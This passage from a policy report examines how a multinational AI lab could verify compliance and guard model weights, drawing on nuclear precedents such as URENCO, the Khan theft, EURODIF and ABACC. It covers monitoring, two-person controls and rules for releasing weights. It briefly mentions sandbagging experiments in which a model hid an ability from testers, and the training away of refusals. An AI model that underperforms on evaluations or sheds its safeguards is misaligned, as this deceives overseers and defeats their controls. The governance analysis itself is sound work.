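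Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that this result depends heavily on the arithmetic. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force never becomes useless, and with a multiplier of 0.95 it becomes almost fully effective. Bunn added that guards can also improve one another's work, since a guard who might run away from a losing fight may stay if there are enough colleagues.

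The same adjustment changes the joint lab's figures considerably. If each new nationality multiplies d by 0.85, detection peaks at about 58 percent with six nationalities and falls to 55 percent with eight. If the multiplier is 0.95, detection is still 85 percent with eight nationalities. The espionage risk is 22 percent either way. Bunn concluded that nobody can find the right number of guards "from first principles alone", and that seems to hold for nationalities too.

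### Let staff observe without being able to carry anything out

Drafters can change the values of d and s, most usefully by giving foreign staff access to the information that would reveal a breach, without giving them the means to remove the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists which employees would know about different violations. The table below adapts that list to a joint lab and adds the case of an undeclared copy.

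| Possible breach | Staff likely to notice | What they need to see | What the lab can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret use of the lab's chips | Data-centre managers and operators | Schedules, chip activity and power use | Weights and training code |
| A second, hidden data centre | Finance, purchasing and construction staff | Orders for chips, contracts and electricity bills | Everything about the model itself |
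| False training records | Researchers and engineers who worked on the run | The records for their own part of the work | The weights file and other teams' work |
| An undeclared copy | Network and security staff | Logs of outgoing data and access to storage | The contents of the weights |

Foreign staff can do most of this watching without being able to copy the weights. It would make sense to place them first in scheduling, purchasing and network monitoring. Checking the training records is the exception, because only people who know how the lab trained the model can tell that a record is false. Staff also take that knowledge with them when they leave, and no rule about custody can stop them.

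An employee may hold evidence of a breach without knowing it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes letting staff compare the lab's official declarations with what they remember of their own work. They would read the declarations on a supervised computer, with representatives of both the lab and the inspectors in the room but unable to see the screen. A technician might notice that a declaration lists a training run on chips that were out of service that week. The technician would leave with no files, and the inspectors would learn only that the declaration was wrong.

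### Require two nationalities for sensitive actions

Some staff have to handle the weights, but the lab can require two people of different nationalities to act together when they do. The rule should cover decrypting the weights, connecting new storage, raising the limit on outgoing data, and moving a backup. A single government could not then steal the weights just by giving orders to its own employee.

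Two-person rules are standard in handling nuclear weapons, and Bunn notes that the forces guarding Russia's weapons use a three-person rule. Bunn also notes that a larger staff, though more likely to include a traitor, has enough people to ensure that nobody is ever alone with something dangerous. This weakens the case against a large staff. If a two-person rule cut each nationality's chance of spying successfully from 3 percent to 1 percent, the total risk with eight nationalities would fall from 22 percent to about 8 percent.

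The two people must also be hard to corrupt or coerce together. In 2004, thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, whose vault opened only if two managers cooperated. According to Bunn and Sagan, the thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and forced both to help. Families in different countries would be harder to threaten at the same time, but a capable intelligence service might manage it. The lab could choose the pairs by lot shortly before each action, so an attacker would not know whom to approach. It should not count two states that routinely share secrets as independent. For the most dangerous actions, it could add a third person from the joint inspectorate.

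The server should require credentials from two people rather than rely on staff to follow a posted rule, because people bend security rules when they have a deadline. But one person should be able to stop a suspicious transfer, since the weights could be copied out while that person waits for a colleague.

Belfield describes a control for training runs that resembles the jointly signed chip licences discussed earlier but needs every party's approval. It would stop an undeclared run that no employee noticed, unless the host bypassed the control. Requiring staff of two nationalities to start each run would be a weaker check, but it would not give every member a veto.

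### Give staff a channel that reaches every member

An employee who finds a breach needs a way to report it that neither the host nor the employee's own government can block. Encrypted messaging is not enough, because the host may have cameras above the desk or have tampered with the computer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends meetings in person, in a nearby building the inspectors control. The lab would regularly send all relevant staff there for visits of equal length, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. If each of a lab's 1,000 staff made four 15-minute visits a year, the visits would take 1,000 hours in total, less than one full-time interviewer works in a year.

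If a report went only to the employee's embassy, the employee's government could suppress it. The joint inspectorate should therefore receive the report directly and immediately tell every member that it has one and what kind of breach it concerns. The details could wait until inspectors had removed any secrets and protected the source. A person who defied orders from home might be unable to return safely, so the other members could promise residence and a job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions asylum as one possible incentive.

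The channel needs limits, or a spy could use it to get secrets out. Staff should be able to describe a breach and say where the evidence is, but not hand over weights, code or training data. Inspectors could then examine the evidence inside the lab. The members should agree which questions inspectors may ask, so that staff can tell the lab if an inspector presses them for trade secrets. Financial rewards may encourage false reports as well as true ones, so the lab should pay only after inspectors have confirmed the breach by other means.

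### Test whether the staff really report

Bunn recommended using mock attacks to find out how guard forces of different sizes perform, and a joint lab could do something similar. The inspectorate could secretly arrange for 500 chips to run an unscheduled job, or for someone to request an unauthorised increase in the limit on outgoing data, and then record who reported it and how quickly. This would measure the detection rate of the staff as a whole, including the effect of any tendency to leave reporting to others. Ten tests would give only a rough answer. If staff reported three, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent.

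The tests would be worthless if staff knew about them in advance. Bunn and Sagan recount that at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant, the security contractor's managers told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings mock attackers would target. The contractor's force earned "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses. A host that wanted to appear closely watched would have a similar reason to leak the schedule, so the inspectorate should choose the dates and tell as few people as possible. Even if the schedule stayed secret, foreign staff might readily report an anonymous test job but stay silent about a real breach if their own government had told them to.

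## What shared uranium plants and cross-national inspectors show

The calculations above used invented figures, but governments have shared uranium plants for more than fifty years, and the record of those plants is the closest available test of mutual verification.

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to about 3.5 percent for most power stations and around 93 percent for weapons. The same machines can do both, and uranium enriched for a power station has already had about six-tenths of the work needed for a weapon. A state that pays for a plant in another country therefore has much the same worries as a member of a joint lab. The host might misuse the plant, and another partner's staff might take the technology home.

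### An authority that does the dangerous work itself

In January 1946 a US State Department committee asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could control atomic energy. The consultants first tried to design a system of inspection, but they concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail if nations kept running their own plants (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*).

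Barnard and colleagues argued in part that an inspector cannot look for a factory that works on a principle the inspector has never heard of, and that a state will hide such a principle if it discovers one. They also doubted that good scientists would take the job, because the motive of policing other people's work was "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". They cite an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single enrichment plant of the type then in use. These inspectors would have to check the instruments and also question people of every rank, which would cause resentment in any country.

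The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium mines, run the enrichment plants and do the research on explosives itself. Its staff would know as much as anyone trying to evade them. They would rarely have to judge a suspect's intentions, because only the authority could lawfully mine uranium, so any other mine would be a violation whatever its stated purpose. The authority could also choose processes and plant layouts that made theft easy to spot, or leave a deposit unmined if it was too hard to audit.

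A joint lab's inspectors could likewise spend part of their time on research, which would keep their knowledge current and make the job easier to fill. The agreement could also ban members from running the model outside declared sites, so that any use at an undeclared site would be a violation, whatever its purpose. But this rule would not expose a host that misused the model at a declared site. Barnard and colleagues considered it much harder to catch a lawful operation "being conducted in an unlawful manner" than one that should not exist at all. They also relied on the size of a secret bomb programme, from the mine to the weapon, to give it away, but a secret copy of a model would be far smaller and easier to hide.

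The 1946 argument gives only limited support to mutual verification. Barnard and colleagues expected people who did the work to understand it better than outsiders, but they wanted to remove national rivalry from the plants, not rely on rival staff to watch one another. They also did not expect the staff to stop a host from seizing a plant, because any international guard would be "little more than a token". They therefore proposed spreading the plants among several countries, so that a state that seized one would gain no advantage over the others. Spreading AI models in the same way would create several vaults and several targets for thieves.

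*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledged that international control would probably speed up the end of the American atomic monopoly, because the authority would need American knowledge. The committee that had appointed the report's consultants estimated that if a well-equipped nation could build atomic weapons within five years, the information needed merely to discuss the plan might save it as much as a year. Neither estimate was tested by carrying out the plan, because the authority never came into being. The United States took a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

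### Scrutiny by colleagues, "provided that there is no collusion"

The idea of shared plants returned in 2004, when the head of the IAEA asked a group of experts to study them. Their report for the IAEA, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), makes the claim about rival staff in almost its modern form. Because people in a multinational team have different nationalities and interests, the experts thought it "reasonable to assume" that involving the team more deeply reduces the risk of diversion, "provided that there is no collusion". They also thought such a team might deter the host from expelling its partners and taking over the plant.

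The experts suggested that the IAEA might be able to do less checking of its own at plants with multinational staff. This was an assumption, as they acknowledged that earlier studies had reached no specific conclusions about what multinational enrichment plants meant for the spread of weapons. A joint lab should be slower to cut its inspections, at least until secret tests have shown that its staff report what they see.

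The same experts warned that wider access to sensitive technology makes it more likely to spread. They separated a partner's involvement in the venture from its access to the technology. A partner might only buy the product, or it might help own and manage the plant, or even help design it. Its access could range from none, to knowing how to operate or assemble the machines, to full knowledge of the technology. A state can therefore sit on the board of an enrichment company without learning how a centrifuge works. This suggests that a member's share of the votes in a joint lab need not determine how much access its engineers have to the model weights.

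### URENCO and the photographer's warnings

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up URENCO under the Treaty of Almelo, which all three had ratified by 1971. It enriches uranium with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that push the heavier atoms towards the wall. The partners mainly wanted to share costs, but they also believed joint management, overseen by a committee of the three governments, would stop the technology from spreading. The first German-owned enrichment capacity was in the Netherlands, under an international team, because a plant on German soil was politically sensitive.

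URENCO was at first less of a joint enterprise than this suggests. According to the IAEA's experts, the partners had each invested heavily in their own centrifuges and decided in 1974 to keep developing them separately. For most of the next two decades, URENCO was three national companies working in partnership. Scrutiny by foreign colleagues was therefore probably weak in the years when the venture suffered its famous theft.

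Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 to 1975 at FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that did centrifuge research for the Dutch side of URENCO. URENCO itself never employed him. In the House of Commons in December 1979, the British MP Tam Dalyell asked whether URENCO's Almelo plant had nevertheless let Khan in for ten days because he supposedly knew about hydrogen corrosion (Hansard, 1979).

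Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, noticed. The Dutch interior ministry's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021) later reconstructed what he did. Veerman said that in mid-1975 Khan asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. That year Veerman twice telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. In 1976, in his manager's car, he expressed surprise that a foreigner was seeing material for which he himself had needed a security check. He kept it vague because he knew that Khan and the manager got on well.

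The parent company's directors did not invite Veerman to a meeting until September 1976, about nine months after Khan had left FDO. He gave them the details with an officer of the Dutch security service present. In mid-1977 he showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked for photographs of secret material. Veerman later told the security service that a director had suggested burning the letter, since it could endanger the firm if the police got it, but Veerman kept it. That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a shortage of work, and he lost his job in July 1978.

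The ministry could not establish whether Veerman named Khan in the telephone calls, and Veerman's own accounts differed over the years. The national ombudsman decided in 1986 that his dismissal was not directly connected with what he had told the security service. But in 2020 the Dutch whistleblowers' authority found it plausible that he lost his job because of his reports, and recognised him as a whistleblower. A minister later wrote to the lower house of parliament, expressing regret that Veerman had never received the appreciation he deserved.

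#### What the partners learned, and when

Dalyell complained that people in the Netherlands had known of the breach for four years before telling Britain and West Germany. The exact delay is hard to establish, and Tony Benn, Britain's energy secretary until May 1979, could not clearly remember when ministers first heard. But nearly three years passed between the meeting the security officer attended and June 1979, when the three governments' committee asked URENCO to review its security.

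Dalyell guessed that the Dutch had kept quiet out of embarrassment. They may also have failed to see how much the breach mattered. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, told the Commons that an internal Dutch investigation had examined how far officials understood the significance of Khan's activities (Hansard, 1980). Britain had received a copy of the report in confidence, and she would not discuss its findings.

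In February 1980 the Dutch parliament received an edited version of the investigation into the Khan affair that left out the 4-M, then a very advanced centrifuge, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Urenco/UCN Almelo*. A radio programme obtained the secret text 25 years later and reported that Khan had taken much more modern technology than the public knew (Kernenergie in Nederland (2005)). The government released the original, the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005), that December.

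A Dutch court convicted Khan in 1983, but the case collapsed on appeal because the summons had gone to the wrong address. Prosecutors decided in 1986 not to try again. In a Tweede Kamer debate in January 2006, MPs asked about former prime minister Ruud Lubbers's claim that the CIA had been involved in letting Khan go. The justice minister had found no evidence of American influence, but by then the criminal file had disappeared. If Lubbers was right, an intelligence service let a thief continue so that it could watch him, and members of a joint lab would have to worry about the same thing happening there.

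Khan's case fits the argument for mutual verification rather badly. Veerman was Dutch and worked for a Dutch firm, so he was not a witness from a rival partner. Khan came from a country outside the partnership, so the case does not show partners stealing from each other. It does show that an ordinary colleague can notice a theft and that managers can fail to act on the warning even when they have security rules to follow. It also shows that protecting a venture's secrets depends on its subcontractors' security. In 1987 it emerged that two Czech trainees might have had access to FDO's secret research from 1968 onwards (Kernenergie in Nederland).

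For Britain and West Germany to respond, someone had to notice the theft, someone had to report it, the company had to act on the report, and the Dutch government had to tell its partners. If each of these four steps had a 70 percent chance, all four would happen only 24 percent of the time. A channel that took Veerman's report straight to all three governments would have removed the last two steps and roughly doubled the chance to 49 percent. The percentages are invented, but the example suggests that a joint lab might gain more from a better reporting channel than from adding staff of another nationality.

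URENCO later became more thoroughly multinational. Since 1993 it has concentrated plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands and research in Germany. Any partner may leave the treaty on a year's notice, but it would then struggle to make new centrifuges alone. A joint lab could similarly prepare data in one country and train models in another. A host would then find it harder to train the next model alone, but it could still run the finished one without help.

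### EURODIF and what Iran's money bought

EURODIF, the other European venture, avoided the risk of partners taking the technology by never giving it to them. France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran all invested, but there was only one plant, which was in France and run by France. It used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, and only France knew how to make the barriers. Each shareholder was entitled to enriched uranium in proportion to its investment.

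The foreign shareholders had almost no chance of detecting misuse, because they took no part in operating the plant. This mattered less than it would in a joint lab, since France already had nuclear weapons and its partners knew it. The partners also never saw the barriers, so France had little to fear from espionage. The IAEA's experts therefore preferred the EURODIF model where most partners had not developed the technology themselves, and the URENCO model where they had. Most members of a joint lab would probably not have developed the technology themselves.

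Iran's experience shows that a country can hold a share in an enrichment plant without obtaining enriched uranium or knowledge of the barriers. Iran lent France money to build the plant and acquired a claim to about a tenth of the output through a joint French–Iranian company. After the revolution of 1979, the new government stopped paying and dropped most of its nuclear programme. When it later asked for uranium, France would not deliver any. The two countries settled the financial dispute in 1991, and Iran got most of its investment back and kept an indirect shareholding.

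The IAEA's experts wrote that EURODIF gave its "European partners" irrevocable security of supply. The word "European" matters because it excludes the partner that France had fallen out with and did not supply. France kept supplying the partners it was on good terms with. Members of a joint lab should expect the same selective withholding, which occurred at EURODIF in a venture with five shareholders.

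Being cut off may hurt a member of a joint AI lab more than a shareholder in an enrichment plant. The shareholder can stockpile fuel while relations are good and use it for years if they worsen, but the lab member can't store answers to questions it hasn't thought of yet. Members may also commit to more than they need. Italy took 23 percent of EURODIF's production, then built fewer reactors than planned and still had to take and pay for its share. Members of a joint lab could face the same problem if they promised to buy a fixed amount of computing and their ministries made little use of it.

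Iran enriched uranium even though the technology was kept from it. Khan confessed in 2004 to selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. According to the same Dutch radio programme, the centrifuges that investigators found in Iran and Libya derived from the modern designs he had taken from the Netherlands. Iran had therefore bought machines based on the technology of a venture it had never joined, after getting nothing from the plant it had helped to pay for.

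### Centrifuges that the operator may not open

URENCO later found a way to supply centrifuges to other countries without revealing how they work. The plant in New Mexico, which opened in 2010, and the French plant that replaced EURODIF's diffusion plant both use its machines. A specialist company builds and installs each centrifuge as a sealed unit, often called a black box, which the operator may run but not examine inside.

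The arrangement suits centrifuges because a good one can spin for many years without maintenance. The operator's staff only need to connect the pipes and power, watch the instruments, and report any machine that fails. They can do this without seeing the rotor, bearings or materials, which someone trying to copy the machine would most want to know about.

Even with the machines sealed, the three URENCO governments had to sign one treaty with the United States and another with France to protect the technology. Some secret information also had to be shared with American regulators so that they could license the plant there. Both buyers were states that URENCO's owners trusted and that already had nuclear weapons, so neither had much reason to break a seal. The absence of a known theft is therefore weak evidence that the seals would stop a determined attempt.

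The "secure weight module" that Gekker and colleagues propose would hide a model's weights from its operator in much the same way. In both cases, the seal protects the technology but does not prevent misuse. An operator could feed uranium through sealed centrifuges repeatedly until it was enriched enough for a weapon, just as a host could ask a sealed model forbidden questions.

The IAEA deals with this at centrifuge plants partly by visiting the centrifuge halls at short notice. Without needing to open a centrifuge, inspectors look at the pipework, measure radiation and collect dust samples, which can contain traces of uranium enriched beyond the declared level. Inspectors of a sealed model would have no such samples to collect and would depend on the protected logs described earlier.

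### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

None of these ventures put rivals in charge of checking one another. The clearest example of an arrangement that did is the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). In the 1970s and 1980s, Argentina and Brazil both stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and worked on enrichment in secret. After civilian governments replaced their military rulers, the two presidents began visiting each other's sensitive plants. In 1991 the countries agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created ABACC to check that they did.

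The central rule of ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspection agency, is that Argentine inspectors check Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones. ABACC has only a small permanent staff, in Rio de Janeiro, and borrows its inspectors from the two countries' nuclear organisations, with several dozen available from each. They cross the border for a mission, answer to ABACC during it, and then return to their usual jobs. They compare a plant's records with what they can weigh and measure, and they check seals and cameras. ABACC carries out roughly a hundred inspections a year. Each country appoints two of the four members of ABACC's governing commission, so neither can outvote the other.

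The IAEA guards against collusion between Argentina and Brazil. Under an agreement with both countries that took effect in 1994, ABACC and the IAEA coordinate their visits and share equipment, but each has to reach its own conclusions. If the two countries agreed to overlook each other's cheating, they would still have to deceive the IAEA's inspectors, who work for neither of them.

Observers generally credit ABACC with turning a few presidential visits into a routine that has outlasted many changes of government. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control exports of nuclear technology, agreed to accept a regional arrangement like ABACC, for the time being, in place of the stricter IAEA inspections it otherwise requires from buyers of enrichment technology. But the two countries had begun to trust each other before ABACC existed, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement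 it caused. ABACC also does not seem to have publicly accused either country of a serious breach, so its record cannot be used to estimate how often it would catch one.

ABACC also depends on reciprocity, which a joint lab with one host would lack. Brazil and Argentina inspect each other, so if Brazil kept Argentine inspectors out, Argentina could keep Brazilian inspectors out in return. The START I treaty between Washington and Moscow worked on the same principle, and even let each side keep inspectors at certain facilities of the other around the clock, as Wasil and colleagues describe. If one country hosts the joint lab, the other members have no comparable site to close to the host's inspectors. Drafters could restore some of the balance by putting the main site in one country and the encrypted backup in a rival member state, with each country inspecting the other's site.

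Espionage has apparently been a minor problem for ABACC, but the conditions were favourable. Brazil and Argentina had each developed their own enrichment technology, so neither had much to gain from copying the other's. Inspectors also make short visits, and the host keeps the machines covered where the design is sensitive, as at Resende.

### Detection, espionage and the difference between uranium and a file

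The four cases suggest which arrangements raise or lower d and s, the chances of detection and of successful spying.

| Case | Chance of detecting a breach | Chance of espionage | Why a joint lab may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| URENCO in the 1970s | Fair that a colleague notices, poor that the partners hear in time | High through a subcontractor, unknown for partners' staff | The partners already had centrifuges of their own, so they had less reason to steal |
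| EURODIF | Close to nil for the foreign shareholders | Low, because they never saw the barriers | Members would care far more about how the host used the model |
| Sealed centrifuges | Good for misuse if inspectors can enter the halls | Low while the seals hold | Nobody has yet built a sealed device that runs a frontier model |
| ABACC | Probably good for declared material, untested for a serious breach | Low | Only the host would have anything to inspect |

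The espionage risks were low because in each case the visitor or partner either never saw the technology or already had something similar. A joint lab can meet the first condition by keeping most foreign staff away from the weights, but it can't meet the second, because its members would be joining to get a model they could not build alone. The good prospects for detection came from inspectors measuring material, not from foreign staff happening to see something. This lends some support to cross-national inspection like ABACC's, but little to the hope that a mixed workforce will police itself.

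Nuclear inspectors also have physical advantages that no rule can transfer to AI. Diverted uranium leaves a shortage in the accounts, and missiles are large. Under START I, inspectors stationed at the other side's facilities could check every vehicle or container big enough to hold a banned item, but such checks would not stop someone from carrying out a copy of a model on a drive in their pocket.

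Stolen nuclear technology also takes years to use, so even a late warning has some value. Dalyell argued that if the Dutch had spoken up at once, Britain might have understood sooner why Pakistan wanted high-frequency inverters, which regulate the speed of centrifuges, and might have blocked their export. Khan had the designs, but Pakistan could not make many of the parts. A thief with a model's weights needs only a few dozen chips, which may already be in the thief's data centre. If the other members heard of the theft three years later, as URENCO's partners may have done, they would be too late to block anything the thief needed.

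Barnard and colleagues also hoped to gain time by "denaturing" nuclear fuel, which means mixing it with material that makes it unsuitable for bombs. They estimated that a state that seized the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to turn it into a few weapons. Scientists later had less confidence in denaturing, but AI developers have no safeguard that takes even that long to undo, since a thief can quickly train away a model's refusals.

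A model's weights are more like the centrifuge drawings than the uranium, because weights and drawings are both information that can be copied while the originals stay in place. In 1975 Khan asked the photographer Veerman to copy the drawings, and Veerman reported him. An engineer could copy weights over a network without asking anyone for help. Requiring two people for every transfer would force a thief to ask someone, who could then report the attempt, although Veerman's experience suggests that someone must also take the report seriously.

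## Deciding when a member may receive a copy

URENCO could not recover the centrifuge designs that Khan had taken. A joint lab might also be unable to recover a copy of its model, even one it had handed over willingly. Before granting a copy, the other members should ask why the applicant needs it and whether access that the lab can later withdraw would work as well.

### Why members want copies

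Most members would probably want a copy as protection against a cut-off. The American order of 12 June 2026 gives some idea of what a cut-off is like, though it is a single case. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. According to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026), the order made no exception for Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy or Japan, despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the government lifted the order on 30 June after a Commerce Department review.

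The restrictions lasted 18 days and did not cover Anthropic's older models. A ministry that could manage with a slightly weaker model would have lost little, but one that relied on Mythos 5 to find flaws in its own software would have had to stop that work without knowing whether the order would last days or years. Abecassis and colleagues add that dependence is worse for governments than for firms, because a firm can change supplier but citizens cannot opt out of public services.

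A member may also have data that it will not send abroad. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), an American nuclear weapons centre, announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. Under its agreement with OpenAI, the laboratory shares the machine with two other national laboratories. A member's defence ministry could reasonably ask for the same arrangement. But OpenAI was supplying its own government, so the case is weak evidence about whether a state would let another state hold a frontier model.

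Other members may want to adapt the model to their own language, laws or industries, or to get faster answers by running it nearby. Some will want a copy so that the host is not the only state with the model. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but Belfield writes that the United States excluded them from its decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war. A member with a copy could use it to search its own systems for flaws that the host might exploit, though it could not stop the host from misusing the model.

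### What the lab can offer instead

| Need | Substitute for a copy | What remains unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against a cut-off | A guaranteed share of the service, with an encrypted backup in another member state | The host can break the guarantee, and the backup opens only if enough key holders agree |
| Use on secret data | Reserved computers at the lab, under the member's control | Data that the host must never see, or that cannot leave the country |
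| Local adaptation | Private fine-tuning at the lab | Very little, unless the training data is secret |
| Speed | Enough reserved chips, and a small local model for urgent tasks | Tasks that need the full model when the network is down |
| A check on the host's power | Shared keys and inspections | A host that has already seized the site |

The agreement would have to define "under the member's control" carefully. If the member could read the weights on its reserved computers, it would effectively have its own copy, even though that copy was held elsewhere. The lab should therefore control the weights and the outgoing connections, while the member decides who logs in, encrypts its own files and keeps its own log. The host could still cut the power or attack the hardware, so this arrangement is more suitable for tax records than for war plans.

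Private fine-tuning works well because it need not change the original weights. A table of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, for example, has 100 million numbers. Engineers can leave it unchanged and train two thin tables, one of 10,000 by 16 and the other of 16 by 10,000, then add the product of the two to the original. The thin tables together have 320,000 numbers, about a third of 1 percent of the original's total. The lab can load this add-on when the member uses the model and unload it afterwards, so many members can share one set of weights. At the same ratio, the add-on for a trillion-weight model would take up about 6 gigabytes. It should stay at the site, because someone could hide part of the weights in a file that large.

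Speed is rarely a good reason to give a member a copy. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if a member is 2,000 kilometres away, its question and the model's answer spend about a fiftieth of a second in transit. The model usually takes much longer to write the answer. A member that complains of slow service probably needs more chips reserved for its use.

The remaining needs mostly concern the host itself. No service that runs in the host's building can fully protect a member from the host, so these are the cases where a copy deserves serious consideration.

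### Three stages for increasingly dangerous models

The most developed published scheme for releasing weights is in *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. The paper proposes a European-led lab that would include trusted outside partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The lab would begin by releasing its models openly, so that small firms could build on them without paying for training.

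Once a model was too dangerous to publish, for instance because of its abilities in cyberattacks or synthetic biology, the lab would license the weights to qualified firms in exchange for programme funding. These firms could build products or sell fine-tuning services, but their customers would have access only through a secure interface. If a later model posed extreme security risks, the lab would keep the weights and set up a product team to serve users directly.

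Members would therefore lose access to the weights as the models became more powerful, which is when a government worried about dependence would want them most. In the middle stage, the licences go to firms, so a ministry might still depend on a company, though perhaps one in its own country.

The plan is more specific about who would set the thresholds than about where they would lie. The lab's leadership would draft a safety framework with a board of independent experts. A board of national representatives would approve the framework and important decisions about releasing models. Their votes could be weighted partly by how much each country had invested, and major decisions would need a supermajority. Petropoulos and colleagues do not seem to say whether a country would have to abstain when one of its own firms applied for a licence. Without such a rule, the countries that had invested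 most could help decide that a model was safe enough for their own firms to hold.

Money could also influence the decision. Petropoulos and colleagues would rather the lab license closed models than serve them directly, and they list licence fees among its sources of income. The lab would lose those fees if it declared a model too dangerous to license. They expect direct service to earn more than the programmes cost, which would reduce the temptation to license a dangerous model, but the lab would have to build that business first.

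The stages also depend on the lab knowing how dangerous a model is when it licenses the weights. In the sandbagging experiments described earlier, one correct example was enough to reveal an ability that the testers had missed. If such an ability were discovered after the lab had licensed the weights, moving the model to the last stage would protect only the weights still at the lab.

### Licensed holders and the comparison with nuclear fuel

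Belfield describes two ways to give participating states access to a jointly trained model. Users in every state could send questions to a central service, which is better for security. Or, if security were good enough, the project could transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each state, which would fine-tune the model for local uses and offer it to users there.

Belfield compares this to a central enrichment plant that sends low-enriched uranium to power stations. The IAEA monitors the stations to stop anyone diverting nuclear material, and a new international AI agency would similarly monitor the lab, the transfers and the licensed holders. It would try to prevent holders from passing on the model or fine-tuning it in ways that gave it dangerous abilities.

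The comparison is less reassuring for AI. A power station needs new fuel every year or two, so a supplier that has found a violation can refuse the next delivery, but a licensed holder can run the same weights indefinitely. The lab could still withhold the next version of the model from a holder that broke the rules. That threat would be weak if the holder was satisfied with the version it had, or if the lab was falling behind its competitors.

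Belfield does not specify what level of security is "sufficiently" high, or who would judge whether a particular kind of fine-tuning was dangerous. A language model trained to find flaws in one hospital's software may be equally good at finding them in another's. Belfield expects the US government to be the main decision-maker in such a project and to consult the other participants. If that applied to transfers too, the US would decide who received a copy, even though the copies were partly meant to guard against the US.

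### A procedure for requests

A joint lab could combine the two schemes by considering both the danger of the model and the applicant's reason for wanting it. It could handle each request in six steps:

1. Assess the danger. The joint inspectorate tests the model without its safeguards and after fine-tuning, since a holder or a thief could make both changes. It compares the results with the best model that anyone can download.
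2. Test the substitute. The applicant tries its task on reserved computers at the lab for a few months and reports what failed. If it fears a cut-off, the lab disconnects it for a day and measures how long the backup takes to open.
3. Verify the holder's security. Inspectors examine the building, staff and network that would hold the copy, before any weights arrive.
4. Limit the copy. The lab offers the oldest or smallest model that can do the job, and binds it to named chips.
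5. Monitor it. Inspectors check the chips, the outgoing data and the record of fine-tuning for as long as the holder has the copy.
6. Set the terms for withdrawal. The holder accepts, before delivery, what will end its licence and what it must then do.

The lab would bind a copy to named chips by encrypting it so that only the secret keys inside those chips could unlock it. The model could not run elsewhere unless somebody extracted the keys or the decrypted weights. Belfield separately proposes unique identifiers and a registry for advanced chips, which inspectors could use to check that the holder still had the right ones. Binding the copy to named chips also limits how much the holder can use the model. A holder with 64 chips could run about two instances of a trillion-weight model, which might serve a ministry but not a country.

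The members should agree on the danger thresholds before the lab trains the model, because afterwards each will know how the thresholds affect its own request. The applicant and the host should probably both abstain from the vote on a request. In a lab with nine members, seven would then vote, and a two-thirds rule would require five of them to agree. The host may insist on a veto, which the United States would have under Forethought's plan, but the host could then refuse the copies that protect others against it.

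Steps four and six can also defeat the purpose of the copy. The expiring chip licences described earlier would let the lab withdraw the copy from a holder that broke the rules, but the host's government could order the lab to withdraw it from a holder that had done nothing wrong. To prevent this, the members could let any one of several governments renew the licences, but then a single friendly government could keep renewing them for a holder that broke the rules.

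### A health ministry asks for last year's model

Suppose a health ministry wants a copy of a year-old model to summarise hospital records, which national law requires it to keep inside the country. If open models still trail the frontier by only a few months, stealing this copy would give a thief little that isn't already freely available. But the ministry could also use an open model instead, so the other members should ask why it needs the lab's. It might answer that inspectors have searched the lab's model for hidden behaviour, while nobody has searched the open one.

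The reserved computers fail the second step because the records cannot leave the country. Hospital networks are hard to secure, so the ministry should keep the copy at a national computing centre and let hospitals send it questions. The lab could also try to remove dangerous knowledge from the copy, a technique called machine unlearning, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that someone might be able to restore what it removes. Unlearning also suits this applicant badly, because a health ministry may need the model's knowledge of viruses.

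Inspectors should test the model again each time the ministry fine-tunes it. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards and standard tests often missed the change. With those conditions, the members should probably approve the request, because the ministry has a need that the lab's site cannot meet and a theft would do limited harm.

### A defence ministry asks for the current model

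Suppose next that a defence ministry wants the lab's newest model for war planning and for finding flaws in military software. It cites Los Alamos and says that its secret files must stay on its own network. The ministry's need is real, but the model is most valuable to a thief while it is new, and the ministry would want a copy without the safeguards that block such work.

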